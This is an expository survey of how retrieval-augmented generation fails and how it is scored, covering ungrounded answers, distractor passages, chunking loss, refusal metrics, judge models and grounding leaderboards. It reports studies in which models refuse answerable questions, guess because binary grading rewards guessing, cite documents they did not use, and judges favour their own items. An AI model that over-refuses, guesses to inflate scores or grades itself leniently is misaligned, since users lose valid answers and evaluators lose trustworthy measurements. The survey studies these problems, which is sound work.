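# Failure modes of retrieval-augmented generation: ungrounded answers, distractor documents and unreliable refusal

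## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where it can fail

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a search system and a language model. The search system, called the retriever, finds passages in a document collection that resemble the question. The language model, called the generator, then writes an answer from those passages. Developers use RAG where a model's training cannot have covered the material. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples.

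The retriever can miss the right document, a familiar problem in search engines. The generator can also fail when the right documents are in its prompt. It may assert things that none of them support, take a fact from a document about something similar, answer a question it should decline, or refuse one that the documents answer.

### Origins

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. A language model stores facts in its parameters, which are numbers set during training. This parametric knowledge is hard to update or inspect, and when the model lacks a fact, it may invent a fluent answer, or "hallucinate". Lewis and colleagues added a second store that people can read and edit, consisting of Wikipedia as of December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words.

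Their retriever turns the question x and each passage z into vectors, q(x) and d(z), and gives the passage a weight p(z | x) proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)). For each of the top k passages the generator computes the probability of an answer y, and the system adds these up in proportion to the weights:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages z

Later systems commonly skip the weighted sum and paste all the passages into one prompt.

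Lewis and colleagues expected RAG to make up fewer facts because the generator would have real text to draw on, and their tests supported this. Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz clues and found the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of them, against 7.1% for a model without retrieval. The team also asked the system who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a Wikipedia index from the matching year, it got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong year's index, it got 12% and 4%, so its answers mostly followed the documents.

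Lewis and colleagues also found that on Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, their system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the correct answer. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy answers from the retrieved text. Some of those answers may have rested on clues in the passages, but the result looks less reassuring now because readers would have no source to check for any that came from knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

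### The pipeline, step by step

In an invented example, a user asks, "Where was the architect of the Norwick Library born?" The collection contains these four passages, among others.

| Passage | Role |
|---|---|
| "Harriet Boyle designed the Norwick Library, which opened in 1931." | Gold: names the architect |
| "Harriet Boyle was born in Dunmere, the daughter of a stonemason." | Gold: gives the birthplace |
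| "Peter Lund, architect of the Norwick Museum, was born in Aldby." | Distractor |
| "Barley ripens earlier than wheat in most northern climates." | Random |

The answer is Dunmere. This is a multi-hop question, meaning that answering it requires combining facts from two or more passages. Gold evidence is the set of passages that a benchmark marks as containing what the answer needs. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) defines a distracting document as one that is close in meaning to the question but does not help derive the answer. A random document is also unhelpful, but it has little resemblance to the question. Removing the passage about Boyle's birth makes the example unanswerable. The remaining documents still contain Boyle's name and a birthplace, but the birthplace is Lund's.

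Before any question arrives, the system splits its documents into passages, or chunks, and a badly placed split can lose an answer. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) describe asking their system which platform a holiday company had introduced in April 2019. The chunk began just after the sentence that named an online booking platform, and the system replied that the documents did not specify one. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this kind of loss in a pipeline that also discarded very short fragments. With chunks of 80 tokens (word pieces), the pipeline lost the answers to 23 of 500 questions before any search began, compared with three for chunks of 140 tokens.

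The retriever scores the chunks against the question and returns the best k. Some retrievers match words, others compare vectors, and hybrids do both. The Norwick question is difficult for retrieval because the passage about Boyle's birth doesn't mention Norwick, a library or an architect, while the passage about Lund shares most of the question's wording. A retriever that ranks by similarity may well rank the Lund passage higher. Semantic search also returns k passages whether or not the collection contains the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which signals a miss when it lacks a page.

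Many systems then run a reranker, a second model that judges each passage against the question and reorders the list. It can raise a needed passage that the first search ranked low, or push one below the cut-off. The system then packs the remaining passages, the question and an instruction into a prompt of limited length. A typical instruction, Muthyam's, is to answer only from the context and give a fixed reply if the answer is absent. Packing also loses evidence. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of systems with tight limits on prompt length, found that packing dropped the answer in 27% of the questions for which retrieval had put every gold passage in the top five.

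The generator then draws its answer from p(Y | I, q, S), in Yeh and Li's notation, where I is the instruction, q the question and S the set of documents. The answer doesn't have to come from S, because what the model learned in training also shapes the probabilities, and the instruction is only more text in the prompt.

In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides the order of these steps. Tang and colleagues contrast this with agentic RAG, where the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often. The model could look up the library, read Boyle's name and then search for Boyle, which makes the second passage much easier to find. If it takes Lund's name instead, it will search for the wrong person.

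### Sufficient context

Before blaming the generator for an answer, one has to know whether the documents in its prompt were enough. Gold labels settle this only approximately. Annotators can overlook another passage that also gives the birthplace, or mark passages that leave a gap. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a definition that uses only the question Q and the supplied context C:

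(Q, C) has sufficient context if and only if there exists an A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given C

"Plausible" here means an answer of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a location.

Sufficiency differs from entailment of a known answer. An entailment test starts with an answer A and checks whether the context supports the proposition that A answers Q. Sufficiency requires only that the context provide some definite answer. A context that entails the known answer is therefore sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail the known answer. For example, if the second Norwick passage contained a misprint that put Boyle's birth in Dunmore, the context would no longer entail the true answer, but it would still be sufficient because it would yield a definite answer. Joren and colleagues accept this consequence deliberately, because a system in use has no answer key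 and can only run a test that does not need one.

Read literally, the formula counts too many contexts as sufficient, so Joren and colleagues narrow it in their remarks. If a passage says only that Ali lives in Paris, "France" is a plausible answer to the question of which country Ali lives in, but they call the context insufficient because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Contradictory or inconclusive passages are also insufficient. An answer may combine stated facts but may not supply a missing link, so a passage that gave the birthplace of Boyle's mother would be insufficient.

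Deciding whether a source supports a statement still takes some judgement, because every reader brings background knowledge to a text. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* that a source P supports a statement s if a generic reader would affirm "According to P, s". The test does not assess whether s is true. A text that dates George Harrison's birth to February 1943 and his first solo album to November 1968 supports the statement that Harrison was 25 at the release, although the reader has to do the subtraction. A text that gives the running times of three films supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only for a reader who knows that those three films are the trilogy.

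Chen and colleagues build insufficient contexts from a question much like the Norwick one, about when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. They delete the passage with the birth year, replace it with one about an award the film won, or keep both passages and ask where the director was born instead. The passages stay on topic in every case, so their relevance is a poor guide to whether they contain enough information to answer the question.

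### The possible outcomes

A generator can answer correctly, answer wrongly or refuse. Refusal here means declining to answer because the evidence is missing or defective, not because of a safety policy. Each response can occur with sufficient or insufficient context, which gives six cases.

| Response | Sufficient context (both gold passages) | Insufficient context (birthplace passage removed) |
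|---|---|---|
| Correct: "Dunmere" | Success | Missed refusal: true but ungrounded |
| Wrong: "Aldby" | Wrong answer despite the evidence, here taken from the distractor | Missed refusal: false and ungrounded |
| Refused | False refusal | Correct refusal |

A model can avoid answering without evidence by always refusing, and avoid refusing needlessly by always answering, so the two error rates have to be considered together. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The smallest, SmolLM2-135M, answered 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence and refused only 0.3% of those with sufficient evidence. Qwen3-14B answered only 40.7% of the questions with insufficient evidence, but refused 27.0% of those with sufficient evidence.

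Researchers disagree about the top right cell. Yeh and Li think an ideal model should point out the missing evidence and still answer if it has the knowledge. When given one random document, Gemma3-27B refused 97.6% of the trivia questions it could answer with no document, which they count as a loss of usefulness. The objection is that a user who asked for an answer from a particular set of files cannot check one that came from elsewhere. If the instruction restricts the model to the documents, answering "Dunmere" without the birthplace passage is an error, but otherwise an answer that openly says it comes from memory is hard to fault.

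### Correct answers without support

An ungrounded answer is one that the supplied or cited documents do not support, whether or not it is true. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives an example in which the answer is true. A model is asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and names Shakespeare, although its context is a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*. That answer is harmless, but a model that goes beyond its context in the same way when asked about an obscure architect can give a false birthplace just as fluently.

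*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) shows how accuracy scores hide ungrounded answers. Bronder gave the model Qwen3-32B small artificial tables in which one decisive field was marked as not supplied, along with a tool that could look it up. Each prompt had two possible hidden values for that field, and the same premature answer was right under one and wrong under the other. In 64 such cases, the model answered without the evidence 21 times and was right by luck in eleven of them and wrong in ten. Accuracy was therefore 54 out of 64, although the visible evidence supported only 43 of the final responses. The rate does not generalise, since Gemma 4 31B looked up the missing field every time in a separate run of 512 responses to similar tasks.

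Memory is one source of such luck, and Joren and colleagues also list yes/no questions and choices between two options. It is unclear how much memory makes a model more likely to answer when the evidence is missing. *MemoReason* (2026) compared factual documents with fictitious ones and found only a statistically non-significant hint that familiar facts have this effect.

A citation does not prove that an answer came from the cited document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" from memory and then looks for a document to cite. If it cites a page stating that Berlin is the capital, the answer is grounded, but the citation misrepresents how the model arrived at it. If it cites a page about Berlin's night-life, the citation does not support the answer. To look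 for this behaviour, they took short phrases that Command R+, a model built for RAG, had already cited and appended them to other documents without any factual context. The model cited the altered documents in 12% of cases when they were chosen at random, and in 57% when they were relevant documents it had not cited before. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the experiment infers the model's process from its citations alone.

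### Retrieval failures and generator failures

A retrieval failure, in the broad sense, is any fault in splitting, ranking or packing that leaves the prompt without enough context. A generator failure is a bad response to the prompt the generator received. The two can occur together. If the pipeline loses the passage about Boyle's birth, retrieval has failed even if the model refuses to answer. If the model answers "Aldby" instead, the generator has failed too.

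When two stages fail on the same question, error counts depend on how the study classifies the error. Leung and colleagues had their annotators assign each error to the earliest stage that failed. When asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on, their system answered the New York Stock Exchange because some irrelevant passages mentioned New York. They classified this as a reranking error, but by the definition above it is also a generator failure, since the passages did not support the answer.

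Leung and colleagues also built an automatic classifier and ran it on 832 errors from an English test set covering finance, law and medicine. It assigned 29.7% to chunking, 31.5% to retrieval, 7.1% to reranking and 32.7% to generation. They then improved the chunking and passed more chunks to the generator. Total errors fell to 534, and the generator's share rose to 53.9%, although the number of generator errors changed little, from 272 to 288. The classifier agreed with human annotators about the stage only 57.8% of the time and tended to assign too many errors to the generator, so the exact shares are unreliable. The shift towards generation errors is still plausible, because better search removes the errors that search causes and leaves the rest.

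Search agents complicate the division because the model writes the queries. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) separates a retriever error, in which a sound query fails to retrieve the evidence, from a search error, in which faulty reasoning produces a bad query. A reasoning error is one the model makes despite having sufficient evidence.

Experimenters can test the generator on its own by removing the retriever. In the gold-only condition, they give the model only the gold evidence. They can then add a distractor or remove a passage, one change at a time. If the prompt contains only the two passages about Boyle and the model still gets the birthplace wrong, the retriever did not cause the error.

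## How answers and refusals are scored

Researchers mostly use a program to label each reply as right, wrong or a refusal, and the choice of program can change a model's score by more than 20 percentage points. They also have to decide how many points a refusal earns, which can reverse the ranking of two systems.

### Matching the answer key

The simplest scoring programs compare strings. Exact match counts a reply as right only if it equals the answer in the key, while substring match accepts any reply that contains that answer.

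exact match = replies identical to the key / all questions

substring match = replies that contain the key / all questions

For the Norwick question, "Dunmere" passes both tests. "She was born in Dunmere" passes only the second, as does the wrong answer "Aldby, not Dunmere".

Joren and colleagues compared substring match with a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers. Their judge labels each reply correct, wrong or a refusal. Substring match rejected "August 13, 1896" because the answer key had "13 August 1896", and "Jerry Buss" because the key had "Gerald Hatten Buss". When one model was asked for Amazon Prime Video's most watched premiere, it only described a plot about the forging of the Rings of Power. Substring match accepted this reply because it contained the title.

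On questions from MuSiQue, a multi-hop benchmark, where the context was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 60.1% by substring match and 83.4% by the judge. GPT-4o scored 64.6% and 83.4%, so its lead disappeared when grading allowed for differences in wording.

String matching also gives a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer, and it ignores the documents altogether.

### Checking claims against the documents

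To measure whether an answer is grounded, a grader can split it into single claims and check each one against the supplied passages:

claim support = claims that the passages support / all claims in the answer

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) is a measure of this type. Suppose the generator replies, "Harriet Boyle designed the Norwick Library, was born in Dunmere and trained in Paris." The passages support the first two claims but not the third, so the score is 2/3. If the reply also said that the library opened in 1931, the score would rise to 3/4 even though the unsupported claim remained. A reply that gave only the opening year would score 1 without answering the question.

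An all-or-nothing rule closes both loopholes. GaRAGe, a 2025 benchmark with hand-labelled passages, scores an answer 1 only if it does what the user asked and the passages labelled relevant support every claim. The score is less detailed, though, because the reply about Paris gets 0, the same as a wholly invented one.

### Counting refusals

Refusal errors come in two kinds, and each needs its own denominator:

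missed-refusal rate = unanswerable questions that the model answers / all unanswerable questions

false-refusal rate = answerable questions that the model refuses / all answerable questions

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) use these definitions for a benchmark they built by altering answerable questions or their passages. They also ask the model to say what is wrong with the evidence. Their "refusal accuracy" credits a refusal only if the model names the right defect, such as a contradiction or a false premise. A model that refuses almost every time it should can therefore still have poor refusal accuracy.

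Some studies combine the errors in an F1 score. For refusals, precision is the share of the model's refusals that were warranted, and recall is the share of warranted refusals that it made. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for refusals depends heavily on the mix of questions. In the single-document version of RefusalBench, about two thirds of the items call for a refusal. A model that refused everything would have a precision of about 2/3 and a recall of 1, giving it a seemingly good F1 of about 0.80.

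The grader must also identify refusals correctly. For *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial RAG products, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires used a small model to sort replies into attempts and refusals before grading. During trial runs, they found that this classifier was failing silently and that the fallback would have scored every refusal as a wrong answer.

### Accuracy against coverage

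A system that can refuse has two figures worth reporting, the share of questions it answers and how often those answers are right:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

Neither means much alone. A system that answers one easy question and refuses the other 99 has a selective accuracy of 100%.

If each answer comes with a confidence score, a developer can make the system refuse whenever the score falls below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off usually lowers coverage and raises selective accuracy, and testing a range of cut-offs shows the whole trade-off. Joren and colleagues obtained scores for open models by sampling 20 answers to each question and asking the model repeatedly whether they were correct. For proprietary models, where so many calls would cost too much, they asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct.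 One system is clearly better than another if its accuracy is higher at every level of coverage. If their accuracy curves cross, the choice depends on how much the user minds a wrong answer.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most benchmarks report neither figure. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring makes guessing the best policy.

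Their proof defines a binary grader as one that gives every response either 0 or 1, and every abstention 0. The test-taker knows this but does not know which responses will earn the point, so the expected score of a response is the probability that the grader accepts it. Every such grader accepts at least one response, so at least one response has an expected score above zero. An abstention always scores zero, so it is never the best choice, however unsure the test-taker is. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point.

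The proof does not depend on where the probabilities come from, so it also applies to RAG. In the Norwick question, if the passage on Boyle's birth is missing and the model assigns "Aldby" even a 5% chance of being right, that answer has a higher expected score than a refusal.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The researchers conclude that adding more hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

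OpenAI's summary of the paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

### A penalty for wrong answers

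The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −k. The average score is then

Q = P(correct) − k · P(wrong)

where the two probabilities are shares of all questions. To find the best policy for a single question, suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Answering has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), and refusing scores 0. Answering is therefore better when

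p − k(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p > k / (k + 1)

At exactly k/(k + 1), the two choices are equally good. With k = 0 the threshold is 0 and the rule reduces to ordinary accuracy. With k = 1 it is 0.5, and with k = 4, the value that Do Rosario and colleagues use, it is 0.8. Kalai and colleagues start instead from the desired threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is the same rule. (For t = 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

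Two hypothetical systems receive the same 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 90 right. System B gets 78 right and 2 wrong, and declines 20.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Selective accuracy | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| Q with k = 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Q with k = 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A scores higher than B on accuracy and with a penalty of k = 1, but lower with k = 4. The order changes at k = 1.5. A has 12 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones than B, so its 20 additional answers were in effect right 60% of the time, which equals the threshold of 0.6 for k = 1.5.

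Choosing k therefore means judging how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong dosage does more harm than a wrong film date, and Kalai and colleagues accept that no benchmark can set a penalty that suits every use. They propose stating the threshold in the prompt so that a model can adapt to it. Otherwise, a developer has to pick a compromise. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) similarly notes that training with a fixed penalty yields only one point on the trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

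Some scoring schemes also give credit for refusing. If a refusal earns *a* points, the threshold becomes (*k* + *a*)/(*k* + 1). One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers the model +1 for a right answer, +0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the probability of being right is above 0.7.

On hard questions, the penalty can rank models that attempt answers below a program that refuses every question. With k = 4, gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA results give Q = −0.82 and o4-mini's give −2.76. The newer model now ranks higher, but both score below the 0 that such a program would get.

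Q also gives full credit to a correct answer that no document supports. To deal with this, Do Rosario and colleagues include questions whose answers they know to be missing from the collection, and score any answer to such a question as wrong, even if it is true. Q's other weakness is that it treats all refusals alike. System B's 20 refusals might be needless or might be correct responses to missing evidence, and only the missed-refusal and false-refusal rates would show which.

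The threshold helps only a model whose confidence is realistic, an assumption that *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) states explicitly. A model that is 90% sure but right only 60% of the time will answer under k = 4 and lose a full point per question on average, since 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1. Researchers measure this mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort N responses into bins by stated confidence, and in each bin b, with n(b) responses, compare the average confidence with the share that was right:

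calibration error = Σ (n(b) / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|, summed over the bins

A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error of 0. The gap between reported confidence and accuracy can be wide. On RefusalBench, Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 68.5% of the time when it reported its highest level of confidence.

### What the argument leaves open

The proof by Kalai and colleagues describes an ideal test-taker under a given scoring rule. They leave open whether a particular model behaves like one, writing that existing models "may or may not" adjust their refusals to a stated threshold. Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

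The SimpleQA figures only partly support the argument. They show that a model that guesses more can score higher on accuracy. But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions at a time when accuracy was the main measure on scoreboards, so developers can train a model to abstain despite the incentive to guess.

It is also impossible to tell from a wrong answer alone why the model gave it. A generator that replies "Aldby" to the Norwick question may be guessing from a weak clue, or it may have confused Lund with Boyle and be confident in its answer. A new scoring rule could discourage the guess but would do little about the confusion. One way to distinguish the two is to vary the penalty for wrong answers and see whether the model starts to refuse. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes such a test, which compares the model's decisions at each penalty with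 the confidence it reported. The model isn't told the threshold, so it has to work out when an answer is worth the risk.

### How far to trust a sufficiency rater

All these formulas assume the labels are correct. For refusals, the crucial label is whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Joren and colleagues assign it with a language model, which they call an autorater. To check the autorater, they labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand, choosing difficult cases, in which the context often named the person or thing in the question without giving the answer.

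Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93.0% of the labels when its prompt included one worked example, and with 87.0% when it did not. An older model trained to detect entailment agreed with 82.6%, and a plain search for the known answer in the context agreed with 80.9%. Unlike Gemini, both of these methods need to be given the correct answer.

The 93% reflects eight errors in 115 cases, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. If researchers used the rater to sort a benchmark and it mislabelled 7% of 500 questions with sufficient context, 35 would land in the insufficient group. A model that answered those 35 correctly from the documents would appear to have answered without evidence. Joren and colleagues list rater error as one explanation for correct answers with insufficient context.

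### Models that grade their own work

A model acting as judge may also favour text it wrote itself. Muhamed and colleagues had four models write RefusalBench's altered questions and the same four verify them. On the single-document version, the models approved on average 91.0% of their own questions and 82.1% of the others'.

Individual models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 was harsher on its own items than the other verifiers were. Nova Pro approved all of its own items, while the other verifiers approved 84% of them. But Nova Pro may be lenient in general, since it approved virtually everything on the multi-document version, regardless of the writer. The average is better evidence of self-preference because every model is both a writer and a verifier in it, so general leniency largely cancels out.

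The verifiers also agreed poorly about which items were sound. Muhamed and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On the single-document version, it ranged from 0.061 (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.442, with a mean of 0.190. These values mean that one model's approval was little help in predicting which items another would reject, though the models could still have agreed on most items. Two verifiers that each approved 90% of items at random would agree 82% of the time, so 83% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.06.

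Muhamed and colleagues therefore kept only items that all four models approved. A human expert then checked 180 of these items from each version and passed 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document ones. Requiring unanimous approval removed many bad items but not all, and it cannot catch a flaw that all four models miss.

Judges agree far more when they have a short answer and a key to compare it with. In a study by do Rosario and colleagues, some of whom are affiliated with one of the vendors they tested, a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash voted unanimously in 98.9% of gradings. The panel's makeup still mattered in close cases. When one judge hit a usage limit, the other two graded 815 answers without it. Adding the missing votes later changed 12 grades, ten of them in favour of the affiliated vendor's product.

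### Groundedness detectors

A groundedness detector checks whether the source passages support an answer. Early detectors were specialised models. In 2024, Niu and colleagues published RAGTruth, a collection of annotated hallucinations, to help develop them. Many evaluations now use a general-purpose language model instead.

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as both generators and judges. They planted errors by rewriting the passages behind questions from GaRAGe. For example, they changed the rise in league attendance credited to the basketball player Caitlin Clark's debut season from 48% to 35%. Each model answered from the altered passages, and then all three judged every answer against the originals, without being told what had changed. A generator that stuck to its documents would produce a known error for the judges to find.

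On the 275 questions whose alterations passed every quality check, the judges' F1 scores for detecting the planted errors ranged from 79.7% to 87.9%, depending on the judge and the generator. The judges missed 15.4% of the answers that plainly repeated the planted claim, which is substantial given that these answers directly contradicted the source in the judge's prompt.

To test for self-preference, Selvam and Ghosh compared judges on the same answer:

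Δ = the matching judge's flag − the average flag of the other two judges

A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, and the matching judge is the model that wrote the answer. Δ averaged −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7) over the answers that adopted a planted error. The judges were about as good at catching errors in their own answers as in the other judges' answers. This does not contradict the RefusalBench result, because deciding whether a test question is well made is more subjective than checking a number against a passage.

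The one clear gap was that when an answer had avoided the planted error, the matching judge flagged it 4.3 points less often than the other judges did. Selvam and Ghosh had one person review 25 of the other judges' apparent false alarms on such answers, and none was clearly a false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, two cases came from mistaken labels, and one was unclear. The answer key recorded only the planted error, while the judges had been looking for any error. One reviewer and 25 cases cannot rule out false alarms in general, but the review suggests that the F1 scores understate the judges' precision.

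### Grounding leaderboards

The best-known public ranking of groundedness is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes the task as writing a long response that follows the user's request and relies only on a document in the prompt. Judge models first reject responses that do not properly address the request, so a model cannot score well with a safe but useless reply. They then check the remaining responses against the document. The top model at launch, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%.

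Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) introduced a second version with improved judges in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. Because the judges changed, the drop from 83.6% does not show that models got worse.

Comparisons within the second version are fairer, and they show that a newer model is not always better grounded. Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points below its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap larger than the margins of error. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. On a companion test of facts recalled from memory, however, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2%. Because grounding is reported as a single score, readers can't tell whether a model lost points by adding unsupported claims or by failing to address the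 request.

Judge error limits how finely such a table can rank models. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges for another part of the suite, on image questions, with human annotators. When the judge reported a contradiction, the annotators agreed 63.4% of the time. Judging text against a document may well be easier, but small differences between models still deserve caution.

In March 2026 the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first in the suite with an average score of 67.71%. That average combines scores for grounding, image questions, recall from memory and web search, so it does not show whether grounding improved.

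## Experiments that add distractor documents to the gold evidence

To find out what distractors do, researchers start from the gold-only condition, add passages that do not help, and ask the same questions again:

distractor loss = accuracy with gold evidence alone − accuracy with gold evidence and distractors

In the Norwick example, researchers would add the passage about Peter Lund to the two about Harriet Boyle and check whether the model still answers "Dunmere". Experiments can add many kinds of documents. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), for example, compares providing only the gold evidence with adding as many as 20 outdated documents, a mix of outdated and merely related ones, or a mix that includes fabrications.

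Information theory gives a reason to treat any loss as the model's failure. Let A be the answer, Q the question, G the gold evidence and D the distractors. Then

I(A; G, D | Q) ≥ I(A; G | Q)

where I(A; G | Q) is the mutual information, a measure of how much G reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already has Q. Extra passages can never lower it, because an ideal reader could simply disregard them. A language model has no such guarantee. It computes its answer from the whole prompt and may give weight to the wrong part.

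Extra passages also make the prompt longer, which can cause errors whatever the passages are about. A careful experiment therefore includes a second comparison, with random documents of about the same length. If distractors cause more errors than random documents, the difference comes from the distractors' resemblance to the question.

An early experiment of this type tested models on arithmetic word problems, without retrieval. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to the problems, and models made more mistakes. For example, a problem about the price of Anna's apples might include her brother's age, which the model should ignore.

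### Distractors and random documents

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, ran the experiment on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. Their distractors were the retriever's highest-ranked passages that lacked the answer, and their random documents came from anywhere in Wikipedia. They tested four small open models and scored the replies by substring match.

With the gold passage alone, Llama 2 7B answered 56.4% of questions correctly. Adding one distractor reduced this to 42.8%. With the gold passage in the middle of 18 distractors, accuracy was 18.0%. The paper reports maximum losses of 25% with one distractor and 67% with many, measured relative to the starting accuracy rather than in percentage points.

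Random documents reduced accuracy much less when the gold passage was next to the question, at the end of the prompt. The table gives accuracy for that position with eight added documents.

| Model | Gold only | With 8 distractors | With 8 random documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.4% | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| Phi-2 | 44.4% | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Falcon 7B | 43.3% | 24.2% | 37.0% |
| MPT 7B | 21.5% | 19.4% | 29.1% |

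Adding random documents improved MPT's accuracy. Llama 2's accuracy fell to 48.6% with one random document, then rose as more were added, reaching 58.6% with 14. Falcon, however, lost accuracy with any number of random documents. When the gold passage was farthest from the question, eight random documents cut Llama 2's accuracy to 31.1%, not much better than the 26.4% it scored with eight distractors.

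Distractors should do more harm than random text because a passage on the right subject contains names and dates that fit the question, which the model can copy into its answer. Why random text sometimes helps is harder to explain. Cuconasu and colleagues give the example of a question about who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. The gold passage states that Solo won it from Lando Calrissian. The model wrongly answered "Han Solo" when it had only this passage, but answered correctly when the prompt also contained passages about a novelist and the history of Android.

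Cuconasu and colleagues also tested Llama 2 with ordinary search results, which were not guaranteed to include the gold passage. Adding 15 random Wikipedia passages to four search results raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Reddit posts and strings of random words helped as well, so the content of the random text cannot be the reason for the improvement. The researchers point to "entropy collapse", in which a model's attention concentrates on too few tokens and its output deteriorates. Random text might help by spreading the attention more widely, but they describe a full theory as an open problem.

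A simpler explanation may be that a longer prompt happened to change MPT's behaviour. MPT answered only about a fifth of the questions when the gold passage was the only document in its prompt, so it was failing for some reason other than noise. The models were also small, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory. In later experiments on newer models, random documents made no difference or did harm, so there is little reason to add them.

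Cuconasu and colleagues also tried a retriever whose training had focused on distinguishing answers from near misses. A single distractor from this retriever still reduced Llama 2's accuracy to 40.7%, slightly lower than with one from the earlier retriever.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Sorting passages into "distracting" and "random" hides large differences within each group. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, therefore give each irrelevant passage a score. They show the model a question q and one passage p, and tell it to answer from the passage alone or reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to decline:

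DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

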